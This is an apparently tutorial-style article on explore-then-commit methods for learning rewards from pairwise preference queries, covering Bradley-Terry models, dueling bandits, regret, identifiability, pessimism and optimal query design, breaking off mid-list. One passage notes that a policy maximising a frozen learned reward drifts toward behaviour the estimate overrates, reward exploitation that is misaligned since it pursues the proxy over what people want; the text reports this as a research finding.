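# Explore-then-commit methods for learning rewards from preference queries

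## What explore-then-commit means when the feedback is comparisons

In explore-then-commit methods, a learner first gathers information, then draws one conclusion from it and acts on that conclusion from then on. When the aim is to learn what people value, the information often comes from preference queries, in which the learner shows a person two options and asks which is better. The learner receives only these choices, not a score to maximize, and must at some point stop asking.

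Suppose a company uses software to write replies to customers. For a few weeks, staff see two drafts of each reply and click on the better one. (*Users as Annotators* (2025) describes a similar task, in which people who help train language models see two replies to a prompt and indicate which they prefer.) The company then uses the clicks to choose one writing style and stops producing second drafts. Every later customer gets the chosen style, even if the clicks pointed to the wrong one.

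*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, gives the usual reason for asking raters to compare replies instead of scoring them. A rater may have no idea whether a reply deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two replies is more accurate. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found some evidence for this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where people compared short clips of simulated robots and Atari games. In some domains, comparisons were easier to give than scores and just as useful for learning what people wanted. But a single comparison gives only the winner, not the margin, so a strong preference and a slight one look the same until someone repeats the question or assumes something about how people choose.

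### Rewards, features and the chance of a win

A *reward* is a number that stands for how good an option is. The learner assumes that this number exists and explains which draft a person clicks on, even though the person doesn't calculate it.

Researchers usually describe each option x by a list of *features*, φ(x), and assume a *linear reward*, r(x) = θ · φ(x), which is a weighted sum of those features. The learner knows the features but has to learn the weights θ. Because the same weights apply to every draft, an answer about two drafts can help the learner estimate the reward of a third.

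| | Answers the complaint | Courtesy | Length | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights θ (unknown to the learner) | 2 | 1 | −1 | |
| Draft A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Draft B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A minus B | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 1.0 |

Draft A is better by 1.0, but people are inconsistent, and some of them will click on B. The standard way to allow for this is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a positive strength and makes its chance of winning its share of the two strengths added together. Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a reward, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does, turns this into

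P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

the logistic function of the difference in reward. A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Chess players will recognise the idea from Elo ratings, where the gap in points between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins.

The last row of the table is the *comparison vector*, the difference between the feature vectors of the two options. Under a linear reward, this vector is all that matters about a query, because the reward difference in the formula is θ · (φ(A) − φ(B)). If both drafts had been equally courteous, the courtesy entry would have been zero, and the learner could not have learned how much people care about courtesy from any number of answers about that pair.

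An option can be a *trajectory*, a whole sequence of situations and the actions taken in them, such as a robot's attempt to clear a table. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give each step a linear reward, add up the rewards in each trajectory, and apply the Bradley-Terry model to the two totals. The comparison vector is then the difference between the two trajectories' features. The learner has to turn people's judgments of trajectories into a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy whose situations are prompts and whose actions are replies, and people judge the replies.

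All of this assumes that one number per option can explain the choices. Preferences can be cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and no set of rewards reproduces that. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) therefore drops the single reward and estimates a matrix that predicts which option beats which. Most work on reward learning keeps the Bradley-Terry model, partly because it is convenient.

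### The bandit problem and the basic loop

The explore-then-commit idea comes from the *bandit problem*, which is named after the slot machine. In each round, a learner picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a noisy payoff. The goal is a high total payoff. Trying an unfamiliar arm might reveal a better option, while sticking with the current favourite collects the payoff the learner already expects, and the learner can do only one of these in each round.

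In a *dueling bandit* the payoff is hidden. The learner picks two options in each round and sees only which one wins. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, a survey of the field, describe the pattern that most of the regret-minimising algorithms up to then had followed. With a fixed number of questions, it goes like this:

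1. Set the horizon T, which is the total number of rounds, and the exploration budget m, which is the number of preference queries to ask before committing.
2. For m rounds, show someone two options and record the winner.
3. Estimate something from the m answers. It may be a reward function or just a tally of how often each option wins.
4. Pick the option or policy that looks best on that estimate.
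5. Use it for the remaining T − m rounds and learn nothing more.

A dueling bandit requires two options in every round, so in step 5 the learner compares its chosen option with itself. The result is a coin toss and carries no information, but by then the learner has stopped gathering information. In the company's case, the customer receives just one reply.

With 10,000 customers and a budget of 200 queries, a wrong choice in step 4 affects the remaining 9,800 customers. A budget of 8,000 queries would make the choice much less likely to be wrong, but would leave only 2,000 customers to benefit from it.

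### Three things to commit to

"Commit" covers more than step 5. A method may commit to its questions, its estimate or its final choice, which are separate decisions with different consequences.

Committing to the questions means choosing all the queries before any answers arrive. Zhan and colleagues point out that methods which alternate between acting and asking leave people waiting while the system gathers new trajectories, whereas a finished list can go out to many people at once. A fixed list also avoids a statistical problem. If early answers decide how often a pair is compared, the number of comparisons is random and depends on the results, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues warn that a simple win rate may then be biased. The drawback of a fixed list is that every question on it gets asked, including those that earlier answers have made unnecessary.

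A learner can instead fit the reward once and then freeze the estimate. In Christiano and colleagues' system, by contrast, the policy kept acting while people compared clips of its behaviour and a neural network refitted the reward to the growing set of comparisons. They report that collecting feedback during training improved performance and stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Their evidence covers only their own tasks, but the same problem could arise elsewhere, because a policy that maximises a frozen estimate will tend towards behaviour for which the estimate is too high, and no new comparisons will correct it.

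The third feature is repeating the final choice, which most people associate with the name "explore-then-commit." It doesn't require the other two. A learner can choose each question based on the previous answer, continually revise its estimates, and still eventually stop exploring and keep choosing the winner.

Some algorithms do all three. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) presents one called BETC-GLM. It first compares enough randomly drawn pairs to test every direction of the features. Then it uses the features of all possible pairs to compute how often to compare each one so that the largest remaining uncertainty is as small as possible, and it asks exactly those queries. Neither step depends on who wins, so the learner could list every query before seeing the first answer. The algorithm then fits the model once by maximum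 likelihood, picking the weights that make the observed answers most probable. From these weights it predicts each item's average chance of beating a random opponent and picks the item with the highest, the estimated Borda winner. In the algorithm's last line, the learner keeps querying that item against itself "for the rest of the time".

REGIME, the algorithm of Zhan and colleagues, has the same structure, with trajectories as the options. It chooses pairs of policies whose behaviour differs in ways that earlier pairs have not covered, runs them to produce trajectories, and only then asks people to label the pairs. Finally, it fits a reward to the labels once and outputs one policy. Because the choice of pairs does not depend on the reward, the same trajectories can be reused with new labels to learn a different reward, such as that of another group of customers, as long as that reward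 is linear in the same features.

### Counting the cost

To say whether a budget of 200 was sensible, one needs a measure of loss. *Regret* is the value lost compared with always having used the best option, and *cumulative regret* adds it up over all T rounds. In a dueling bandit each round involves two options, and it isn't obvious which of them to count. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, set out the two standard choices. With x* for the best option and x, x′ for the pair shown, the loss in a round is

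- *average regret*: r(x*) − (r(x) + r(x′)) / 2
- *weak regret*: r(x*) − max(r(x), r(x′))

Suppose draft A from the table is the best draft, and the learner shows it next to draft B. The average regret is 0.5, but the weak regret is zero because the best draft was one of the two shown. Weak regret never exceeds average regret, and a learner that has found the best option can keep comparing it with other options indefinitely without adding to its weak regret.

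Whether weak regret is the right measure depends on what happens to the losing option. If a member of staff reads both drafts and sends only the better one, weak regret is a fair measure (provided the staff pick well), because the customer never sees the other draft. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, the paper by Yue, Broder and colleagues that launched the field, was motivated by a different case, in which a search engine compares two ranking methods by mixing their results into one list and recording which results people click. The user sees results from both methods, so a bad one does harm even when it loses. Counting the loss from both options also makes committing meaningful, since the loss in a round reaches zero only when the best option appears twice.

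Whether regret counts the opponent as well as the first item changes which algorithms look good. A well-known trick turns a dueling bandit into an ordinary one by choosing the first item with any standard bandit algorithm, drawing its opponent at random, and treating a win as a reward. This works well if regret counts only the first item. Wu and colleagues counted both in simulations over a million rounds, and the regret of the method that used the trick kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds, because its random opponents never got any better.

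The terminology is inconsistent. Yue and colleagues define strong regret as the sum of the losses from the two options, or twice their average, while Busa-Fekete and colleagues define it as the larger of the two losses. The units also vary. Ben Yahmed and colleagues measure loss in reward, while the other two papers measure it by how far the best option's chance of winning exceeds one half. The gap between drafts A and B is 1.0 on the first scale and about 0.23 on the second.

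*Simple regret* ignores the exploration phase and looks only at the final choice x̂. It equals r(x*) − r(x̂). For an explore-then-commit method the two measures fit together neatly:

cumulative regret = loss during the m exploration rounds + (T − m) × simple regret.

In the commit phase both options are the same, so average and weak regret are equal there and differ only during exploration. A small error in the final choice can add more regret than all of exploration. For example, if the learner explores for 200 of 10,000 rounds with a regret of 0.5 per round, exploration adds 100. If the option it then commits to is worse than the best by 0.05, the remaining 9,800 rounds add 490.

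The remaining measure, *sample complexity*, is the number of queries a method needs before it can stop with a stated guarantee. The guarantee is usually that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final choice is within ε of the best. Every query counts equally, whatever options it shows. This suits paid annotators, who aren't harmed by reading a bad draft and cost the same whichever drafts they read. REGIME has a guarantee of this kind, and the number of labels it needs grows as 1/ε², so halving ε takes about four times as many labels.

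A method that uses few queries will not necessarily have low regret. Yue and colleagues give the example of a knockout tournament in which three poor options, almost equally poor, meet in the same group. If one option beats another with a probability that differs from 1/2 by γ, telling which is better takes on the order of 1/γ² comparisons. The tournament therefore shows the user many poor options just to determine which of the three is least poor. A learner that serves live users should drop all three as soon as it can tell they are not the best. However, the regret of exploring cannot exceed the number of queries when the loss in each round is at most 1, as it is on the win-probability scale.

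### From medical trials to the Interleaved Filter

The idea is much older than dueling bandits. In 1952 the statistician Herbert Robbins analysed a rule that spreads exploration out over time. It plays the option with the best average so far, except at preset times when it has to try each of the others. In 1963 Francis Anscombe considered doing all of the exploration at the start, in medical trials where the patients in the trial risk getting the worse treatment and later patients receive whichever treatment did better. Since then the approach has had several names, including forced exploration, explore-first and explore-then-exploit.

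Explore-then-commit work began using comparisons in 2009, when Yue and Joachims, in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, treated tuning a search engine as a series of duels, or pairwise comparisons, between settings in a continuous range. A paper by Yue, Broder and colleagues from the same period gave the general recipe for K separate options, which is to run any exploration routine that returns a winner, then compare the winner with itself until round T. They used an exploration routine called *Interleaved Filter*.

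The algorithm starts with a random candidate and repeatedly compares it with each remaining option in turn. For each opponent, it tracks the candidate's win rate and a margin of error, √(log(1/δ)/t) after t comparisons, where δ = 1/(TK²) for K options and T rounds. If the win rate rises above 1/2 by more than the margin, the algorithm drops the opponent. If it falls below 1/2 by more than the margin, the opponent replaces the candidate, which is dropped, and the counts reset to zero. The algorithm stops when one option is left. Comparing the opponents in turn lets it drop clearly worse options early. With five options and 10,000 rounds, it drops an opponent that loses 80% of its comparisons after roughly 140 of them, while one that loses 60% can take about 1,240.

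A second version adds pruning. Whenever an option decisively beats the current candidate, the algorithm also eliminates every option that was trailing the candidate, even if the evidence against that option was still short of the usual standard. This is safe if preferences are consistent in strength, meaning that if C is better than B, then C does at least as well as B against any weaker candidate. So if B has just beaten the candidate decisively and C was losing to it, C is very unlikely to be better than B. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies this assumption. With pruning, the expected regret matches the best any algorithm can achieve, up to a constant factor.

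The Interleaved Filter makes only the last of the possible commitments. It chooses questions based on earlier answers, its win rates change throughout, and the length of the exploration phase is unknown until it ends. But it needs the horizon T in advance to choose a δ that keeps the chance of returning the wrong option below 1/T. A wrong commitment adds regret at most proportional to T, so such mistakes add at most a constant to the expected regret.

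Later work loosened both requirements. Yue and Joachims, in *Beat the Mean Bandit*, allowed preferences that break the consistency rule to some degree. The algorithm in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (2013) has no separate phases, so it doesn't need to know T. Much of the field has since moved away from separate phases too. The 2026 algorithm of Ben Yahmed and colleagues refits its reward estimate in every round and picks the pair with the best combination of high estimated reward and uncertainty about which of the two is better. Theorists still study explore-then-commit, though. In the same year, Lee and colleagues proved guarantees for a method that keeps updating and for one that explores first and then commits, and they used the second for problems with many features.

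## Recovering a reward from the answers

After its first phase, an explore-then-commit learner has to infer a reward from the answers it collected. How well it can do this depends on whether people make mistakes in their answers, and those mistakes can make the reward easier to recover.

### When people never make mistakes

Suppose first that people always pick the option with the higher reward. If someone prefers option x to option x′, the weights θ must satisfy θ · (φ(x) − φ(x′)) ≥ 0. This rules out half of all weight vectors, those on the wrong side of a line through the origin (or a flat surface, with more than two features). The weight vectors that fit every answer form the *feasible set*.

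Say the company describes each reply by two features: how many days sooner it arrives and how many more paragraphs of advice it contains than the standard reply. Each day sooner is worth w₁, and each extra paragraph is worth w₂.

| Reply | Days sooner | Extra paragraphs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 0 | w₁ |
| Detailed | 0 | 1 | w₂ |
| Standard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow | −1 | 2 | 2w₂ − w₁ |

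Staff have seen the first three. They prefer fast to detailed, so w₁ ≥ w₂, and detailed to standard, so w₂ ≥ 0. The feasible set is therefore every pair of weights with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ 0.

The company is considering adding a slow reply, which takes a day longer than the standard reply but has two more paragraphs. It beats the standard reply only if two paragraphs are worth more than a day. With weights (3, 2) the slow reply wins by 1, and with weights (3, 1) it loses by 1. Both pairs of weights fit the two answers already collected. Asking for a comparison of the fast and standard replies won't help, because those two answers already imply the result. So the company can't learn whether to introduce the fourth reply from error-free answers about the first three, however many it collects.

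Researchers call this *partial identifiability*. Here the company could ask about the slow reply, but a learner that will later choose among thousands of options can't ask about all of them.

### What comparisons can never settle

Some ambiguity about the reward would remain even if people compared every pair of options. Multiplying every reward by ten, or adding the same constant to each, would not change any error-free answer. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which changes to a reward would leave the data the same for several kinds of feedback, assuming unlimited data.

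Trajectories allow a less obvious change to the reward, called *potential shaping*. It assigns a number to every situation a robot can be in, adds that number to the reward when the robot enters the situation, and subtracts it when the robot leaves. With the right discounting, these terms cancel along the way, and the total for a trajectory shifts by an amount that depends only on where it started. If all starting situations have the same number, every comparison of complete trajectories comes out as before. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the robot stays in the same environment, because potential shaping doesn't change which policy is best.

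Not knowing the size of the differences is more serious. Suppose the company can't guarantee speed, and trying for the fast reply produces it half the time and the standard reply otherwise. Trying is then worth w₁/2 on average. It is better than always sending the detailed reply only if w₁ is more than 2w₂, which is the same question that arose with the slow reply. Error-free answers give only an order, which isn't enough to determine whether a gamble is worth taking. Skalse and colleagues conclude that such answers are not enough to find the best policy in environments that involve chance.

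Mistakes supply what is missing, if they follow the Bradley-Terry model:

| Weights | Fast beats detailed | Detailed beats standard | Slow minus standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 73% | 88% | +1 |
| (3, 1) | 88% | 73% | −1 |

The three familiar replies are in the same order in both rows, but the percentages differ. Someone who repeats the questions often enough can therefore tell the rows apart and predict how the slow reply will do. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, with unlimited noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length, the learner can recover the reward of every move possible in the environment. They stress that this result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. If people err in some other pattern, the rewards inferred from the same percentages will have the wrong sizes.

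People's answers cannot constrain the reward for moves that are impossible during training. If the robot later works somewhere that allows those moves, their learned reward is arbitrary. The problem is worse for rewards learned from some kinds of expert demonstration. Skalse and colleagues show that when these rewards can depend on where a move leads, the learned reward can take any value wherever the new environment responds differently from the old one.

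### Choosing one reward for a given use

Most reward-learning methods deal with a feasible set by picking some member of it and acting as if that were the truth. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that nothing recommends one member over another, and that the user gets no warning of how wrong the choice could be. They start from what the reward is for. For each use they define a loss L(r, x), which is the harm done by decision x if r is the true reward, and they choose the decision whose worst case is mildest:

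choose x to minimise the largest L(r, x) over all r in the feasible set.

They call the loss that remains the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for that use. If it is too high, the learner needs more answers.

In the earlier example, the company has two error-free answers and wants to estimate how much better the slow reply is than the standard one. This difference is 2w₂ − w₁. If every weight is between −1 and 1, the difference could be anything from −3 to 3 before the first question. After the two answers, it lies between −1 and 1. The best robust guess is 0, which may be off by as much as 1, so the company still doesn't know which reply is better.

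But if the company only wants to commit to one of the four replies, the two answers are enough. Fast is at least as good as detailed and standard, and because w₁ ≥ w₂, it is also at least as good as slow (w₁ ≥ 2w₂ − w₁). The worst-case loss from choosing fast is therefore zero, even though the reward is still largely unknown.

Lazzati and Metelli give an algorithm, Rob-ReL, for estimating how strongly someone prefers one policy to another. It searches the feasible set for the reward that makes the difference between the policies as large as possible, then for the one that makes it as small as possible. Its estimate is the midpoint of these two differences, and its worst-case error is half the distance between them. Both searches are convex problems, so any local optimum is also a global one. The algorithm alternates between adjusting the reward and adjusting the penalties for violating each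 piece of feedback.

An illustration of Rob-ReL uses a simulated person, Alice, who values objects on a three-lane road. Her true preference for always steering right over always steering left is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback (one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three of trajectories) were consistent with any value from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returned the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary member of the feasible set could have been wrong by up to 1.64. The robust estimate was off by only 0.19, but because the range includes zero, the feedback did not establish which policy Alice prefers.

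Guarding against the worst case makes sense when, as Lazzati and Metelli assume, there is no reason to think some feasible rewards are more likely than others. Otherwise, a learner might do better by averaging over them. A more practical problem is that hard constraints don't allow for mistaken answers. If one distracted employee chooses standard over fast, the company has to add w₁ ≤ 0 to w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ 0, and the only weights left are (0, 0). Rob-ReL's guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it requires at least one reward that satisfies every constraint by some margin.

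### Fitting noisy answers

The usual way to tolerate mistakes is to fit the weights by maximum likelihood, as BETC-GLM does. For query i, let zᵢ be the comparison vector, taken as winner minus loser, and let σ be the logistic function. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the logarithm of the probability of all m answers is

ℓ(θ) = log σ(θ · z₁) + log σ(θ · z₂) + … + log σ(θ · z_m).

The *maximum likelihood estimate* θ̂ is the weight vector that makes this sum largest. A wrong click now slightly lowers the sum for the true weights instead of eliminating them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents this formula as the standard way to train a reward model for a language model, with a neural network's score in place of θ · φ.

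If there are only two replies to compare and one wins 60 of 100 comparisons, the estimated reward difference is the value at which the model predicts a 60% win rate, which is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Its standard error is 1/√(100 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.20. The 95% interval runs from just above 0 to 0.81, so a hundred answers are barely enough to show that the first reply is better. If it had won all 100, the estimate would have been infinite. Theorists avoid this by capping the size of the weights.

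With many options, the learner needs to know how far to trust a prediction about a pair that nobody has compared. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a bound on the error of θ̂. When the queries have tested every direction, it implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every comparison vector z,

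|z · θ̂ − z · θ| ≤ C κ √(d + log(1/δ)) × √(zᵀV⁻¹z).

Here d is the number of features, C is a constant, and κ depends on how lopsided the comparisons can be. V is the *information matrix*, the sum of zᵢzᵢᵀ over all queries. Only the last factor depends on z, and it is smaller the more often the learner has tested the direction of z.

The proof shows that the peak of the log-likelihood is no further from the true weights than the slope at those weights divided by the curvature. The log-likelihood curves downwards around its peak, more steeply in directions with more queries. Its slope at the true weights is zero on average, but randomness in the answers moves it away from zero.

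Suppose staff compare the fast reply with the detailed reply in 100 queries, and the detailed reply with the standard reply in another 100. The comparison vectors are (1, −1) and (0, 1). The factor √(zᵀV⁻¹z) is 0.10 for both pairs and 0.14 for slow against standard, even though nobody has seen the slow reply. If fast wins 73 times and detailed wins 88 times against standard, the estimated advantage of slow over standard is 1.0, with a standard error of 0.38. If all 200 queries had compared fast with detailed, V would have had no inverse, and the data would not have limited the error in this estimate.

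The constants in this bound are crude because it treats every answer as if it came from the most lopsided pair possible. *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model* (2020) replaces V with a matrix that weights each query by how much it reveals, and the resulting bound matches the large-sample standard error up to constant factors. The new bound requires an initial batch of data and a list of queries fixed in advance. A learner that chooses later queries based on earlier answers violates the second condition and has to use a looser bound.

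Rewards represented by neural networks are harder to recover. For rewards that are not linear in the weights, Zhu and colleagues obtain a bound with an extra term that doesn't shrink as the number of answers grows, and they leave open how to remove it.

### Why near-certain answers teach little

An observed win rate is always slightly off, and the learner has to convert it into a reward difference. The conversion magnifies the error by one over the slope of the logistic function. The slope at a reward gap of x is

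σ(x)(1 − σ(x)) = 1/(1 + e^−x) × 1/(1 + e^x) = 1/(2 + e^x + e^−x),

so the inverse slope is 2 + e^x + e^−x. The constant κ in the error bound is its value at the largest gap that can occur. For a single pair, the standard error after n queries is the square root of the inverse slope divided by n, which gives the last column here:

| Reward gap | Chance that the better option wins | Inverse slope | Queries for a standard error of 0.2 |
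|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 127 |
| 3 | 95% | 22 | 553 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 3,760 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 551,000 |

A handful of answers is still enough to rank a lopsided pair, but estimating the size of the gap takes many more. This matters when the learner compares good options only with bad ones. Suppose two good replies are worth 5 and 6 and a poor one is worth 0. The good replies beat the poor one 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, and separating them by two standard errors takes about 4,400 of these queries. It takes about 20 if the learner compares the good replies with each other.

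Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) make this point about language models trained on people's preferences (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback) in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*. If the second reply in each query comes from a weak model, the first wins whether or not it is good. They prove that a better opponent solves the problem. When a reply's reward exceeds its opponent's by no more than 1, its reward falls short of the best reply's by at most 20R_max times its shortfall in win rate, where R_max is the range of rewards. This factor grows linearly with the range, not exponentially. But finding a good opponent requires some learning first. Their method replaces the opponent at intervals as the policy improves, which a learner with one fixed list of questions can't do.

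In Zhan and colleagues' guarantee for REGIME, the number of labels grows with the square of κ. They print κ as 2 + e^(2r_max) + e^(−2r_max), where r_max is the largest total reward of a trajectory. But they define κ as the largest inverse slope over gaps up to r_max, which gives an exponent of r_max instead of 2r_max, and later in the paper they describe κ as growing like e^(r_max). For r_max = 5, κ is about 22,000 with the printed formula and 150 with the smaller exponent. Zhu and colleagues make a similar slip, with an exponent in the proof twice the one in the lemma. Neither slip changes the form of the result, but the choice of exponent matters when using these bounds to set a label budget.

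Long trajectories make κ large because their rewards add up. Zhan and colleagues therefore also analyse queries in which people compare two actions in the same situation, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards. The exponent then contains only the most that a single action can gain or lose, which is often much less than the total for a trajectory, since a good policy can usually recover from one bad move. These queries are harder to answer, because the person has to imagine what the best behaviour would be.

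### Acting on the best estimate or a cautious one

The *greedy* choice is to commit to whatever θ̂ ranks highest. Zhu and colleagues built a small example in which this fails no matter how many answers the learner has. In a version of their example about replies to customers, the two features are whether a reply contains a sales pitch, with a true weight of −1, and whether it uses the customer's name, with a true weight of 0.1.

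| Reply | Pitch | Name | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch and name | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Pitch only | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Name only | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Of n queries, all but one compare the two replies that contain a pitch, and the remaining query compares the pitch-only reply with the plain one. The pitch has a 27% chance of winning that query. If it wins, the estimated weight on pitches is positive, and the greedy learner commits to a reply with a pitch, losing at least 1 compared with the best reply. The expected loss stays above 0.1 even if n is a million, because the extra queries are all about names.

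Their remedy is *pessimism*, which means ranking options by the lowest reward they could plausibly have. The score of option x is

θ̂ · (φ(x) − v) − c √((φ(x) − v)ᵀV⁻¹(φ(x) − v)),

where c comes from the error bound and v is the feature vector of a reference option. Some reference is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences. With the plain reply as the reference and 1,001 queries, the square root is 0.03 for name only and at least 1 for both replies with a pitch. The penalty sinks the pitches, and the learner's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on pessimism by more than a constant factor in the worst case, provided the data cover the best option well.

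The choice of reference can affect which option the learner picks. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. In their example that is pitch only, which appears in every query. Relative to this reference, the two options with a pitch are well tested, while plain and name only get the large penalty, so the cautious learner tends to choose a pitch. Pessimism favours options that the data firmly connect to the reference, which helps only if the best option is among them.

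Later work found conditions under which the greedy choice is good enough. Developers of language models usually subtract a penalty from the reward, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, for moving the probabilities of replies away from those of a reference model. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, show that with this penalty, a policy fitted greedily to a fixed set of comparisons gets within ε of the best penalised value after a number of comparisons of order 1/ε. Without the penalty, the usual order is 1/ε². The penalty helps because, for rewards between 0 and 1, the best penalised policy never makes a reply more than e^η times as likely as the reference model does, where a larger η means a weaker penalty. This limits how much probability the policy can put on a reply whose estimated reward is high only by chance.

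This result holds only if the comparisons cover the replies that the reference model produces. The number of comparisons required also contains the factor η e^(2η), so raising η from 1 to 5 multiplies it by about 15,000. A weaker penalty therefore gives less protection. The paper's simulations used η = 1 and tested only a version that keeps collecting answers.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, separates recovering the whole penalised policy from picking the best reply, two goals that this kind of analysis tends to merge. The first requires getting the probability of every reply right, while the second only requires ranking the best reply first, which can be far easier. For example, when one of two options wins 60% of the time, going from 100 to 400 queries only halves the standard error of the reward difference, but it cuts the chance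 of ranking the worse option first from about 2% to about 2 in 100,000. Kang proves that the expected loss of the top-ranked reply falls exponentially with the number of comparisons if both replies in each query come from the reference model and the best reply leads all others by a fixed margin.

The margin has to hold under every reward the learner considers possible, not just the true one. The slow reply beats the standard one under the weights (3, 2), ties with it under (3, 1.5), and loses to it under (3, 1). Any continuous range of weights that leaves the best reply in doubt contains such ties, where the margin is zero, so Kang's theorem doesn't cover the ordinary linear model. The theorem suits a learner that chooses among a limited number of clearly different rewards.

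An explore-then-commit learner can also avoid this problem by choosing its own questions. In the sales pitch example, if 100 of the 1,001 queries had compared pitch only with plain, the chance that the pitch won at least half of them would have been about one in a million, and the greedy choice would have been safe. REGIME relies on its choice of queries in this way, and acts greedily on its fitted reward with no allowance for uncertainty.

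## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

A learner that picks its own questions should keep the factor √(zᵀV⁻¹z) from the error bound small for every comparison vector z that might matter. Suppose the learner knows all the options and their features and can show people any pair.

### Random pairs, greedy choices and designs

The easiest plan is to draw pairs at random, but this works badly if some of the options are nearly the same. Say the company adds a fourth reply, fast-plus, to the fast, detailed and standard ones. It is the fast reply with one more sentence, or a tenth of a paragraph, so its features are (1, 0.1). There are now six possible pairs, and random sampling uses a sixth of its queries to compare fast with fast-plus. The comparison vector for that pair is (0, 0.1), so each answer adds only a hundredth as much to V as an answer comparing detailed with standard, whose vector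 is (0, 1).

In *greedy selection by uncertainty*, the learner computes zᵀV⁻¹z for every pair, asks about the pair with the largest value, updates V, and repeats. V must be invertible from the start, so in practice the learner adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to it. Because V depends on the questions and not on the answers, the learner can choose every question in advance.

An optimal design sets all the proportions at once. Let π(z) be the share of queries that go to the pair with comparison vector z, and let V(π) be the sum of π(z)zzᵀ over all pairs. After m queries in these proportions, V is m times V(π), and the squared uncertainty about z is zᵀV(π)⁻¹z divided by m. There are two common ways to define the best π:

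- A *D-optimal* design maximises the determinant of V(π). The volume of the region of plausible weights is proportional to one over the square root of this determinant, so the design makes that region as small as possible.
- A *G-optimal* design minimises g(π), the largest value of zᵀV(π)⁻¹z over all pairs. It makes the worst-tested pair as well tested as possible.

### The best possible worst case

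Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the same designs achieve both goals. If the comparison vectors span all d dimensions of the feature space, the smallest possible g(π) is d. At least one optimal design uses no more than d(d + 1)/2 different pairs, however many the learner could choose from.

The average of zᵀV(π)⁻¹z over the pairs, weighted by each pair's share of the queries, is always d. Since g(π) is the largest of these values, it can't be less than d. It equals d only if every pair that the design uses has the value d and no other pair exceeds it.

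So with two features, the best worst-case value is 2. The table gives zᵀV(π)⁻¹z for each pair under three designs. The "original three" design divides the queries equally among the three pairs that don't involve fast-plus.

| Pair | Comparison vector | All six equally | Original three equally | Optimal design | Share in optimal design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, detailed | (1, −1) | 2.40 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 36% |
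| Fast, standard | (1, 0) | 2.10 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 0 |
| Detailed, standard | (0, 1) | **2.97** | 2.00 | 2.00 | 28% |
| Fast-plus, fast | (0, 0.1) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Fast-plus, detailed | (1, −0.9) | 2.10 | 1.82 | 1.80 | 0 |
| Fast-plus, standard | (1, 0.1) | 2.40 | **2.22** | 2.00 | 36% |

These values determine how many queries the company needs, since the squared uncertainty is the value divided by m. Bringing √(zᵀV⁻¹z) down to 0.10 for every pair takes 200 queries with the optimal design, 222 with the original three pairs and 297 with all six. Random sampling therefore requires almost 50% more queries than the optimal design. Ignoring the near-duplicate requires only 11% more, so most of the reduction comes from not asking about it.

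The gap can be much wider. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where all but one of L questions test the same thing. If each question is a single pair, uniform sampling gives the odd one out only 1/L of the queries, while an even split between the two kinds of question gives it half. Uniform sampling therefore needs L/2 times as many answers for the same worst-case precision, which is 1,000 times as many with 2,000 questions. The paper also notes that uniform sampling is hard to beat when the features already cover the space fairly evenly, so it is worth checking the features before building anything elaborate.

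### Computing the design with Frank-Wolfe

With thousands of pairs, nobody can find the best proportions by hand. The usual method is the *Frank-Wolfe algorithm*, which improves a design by moving weight to one pair at a time:

1. Start with any proportions that test every direction, such as equal shares.
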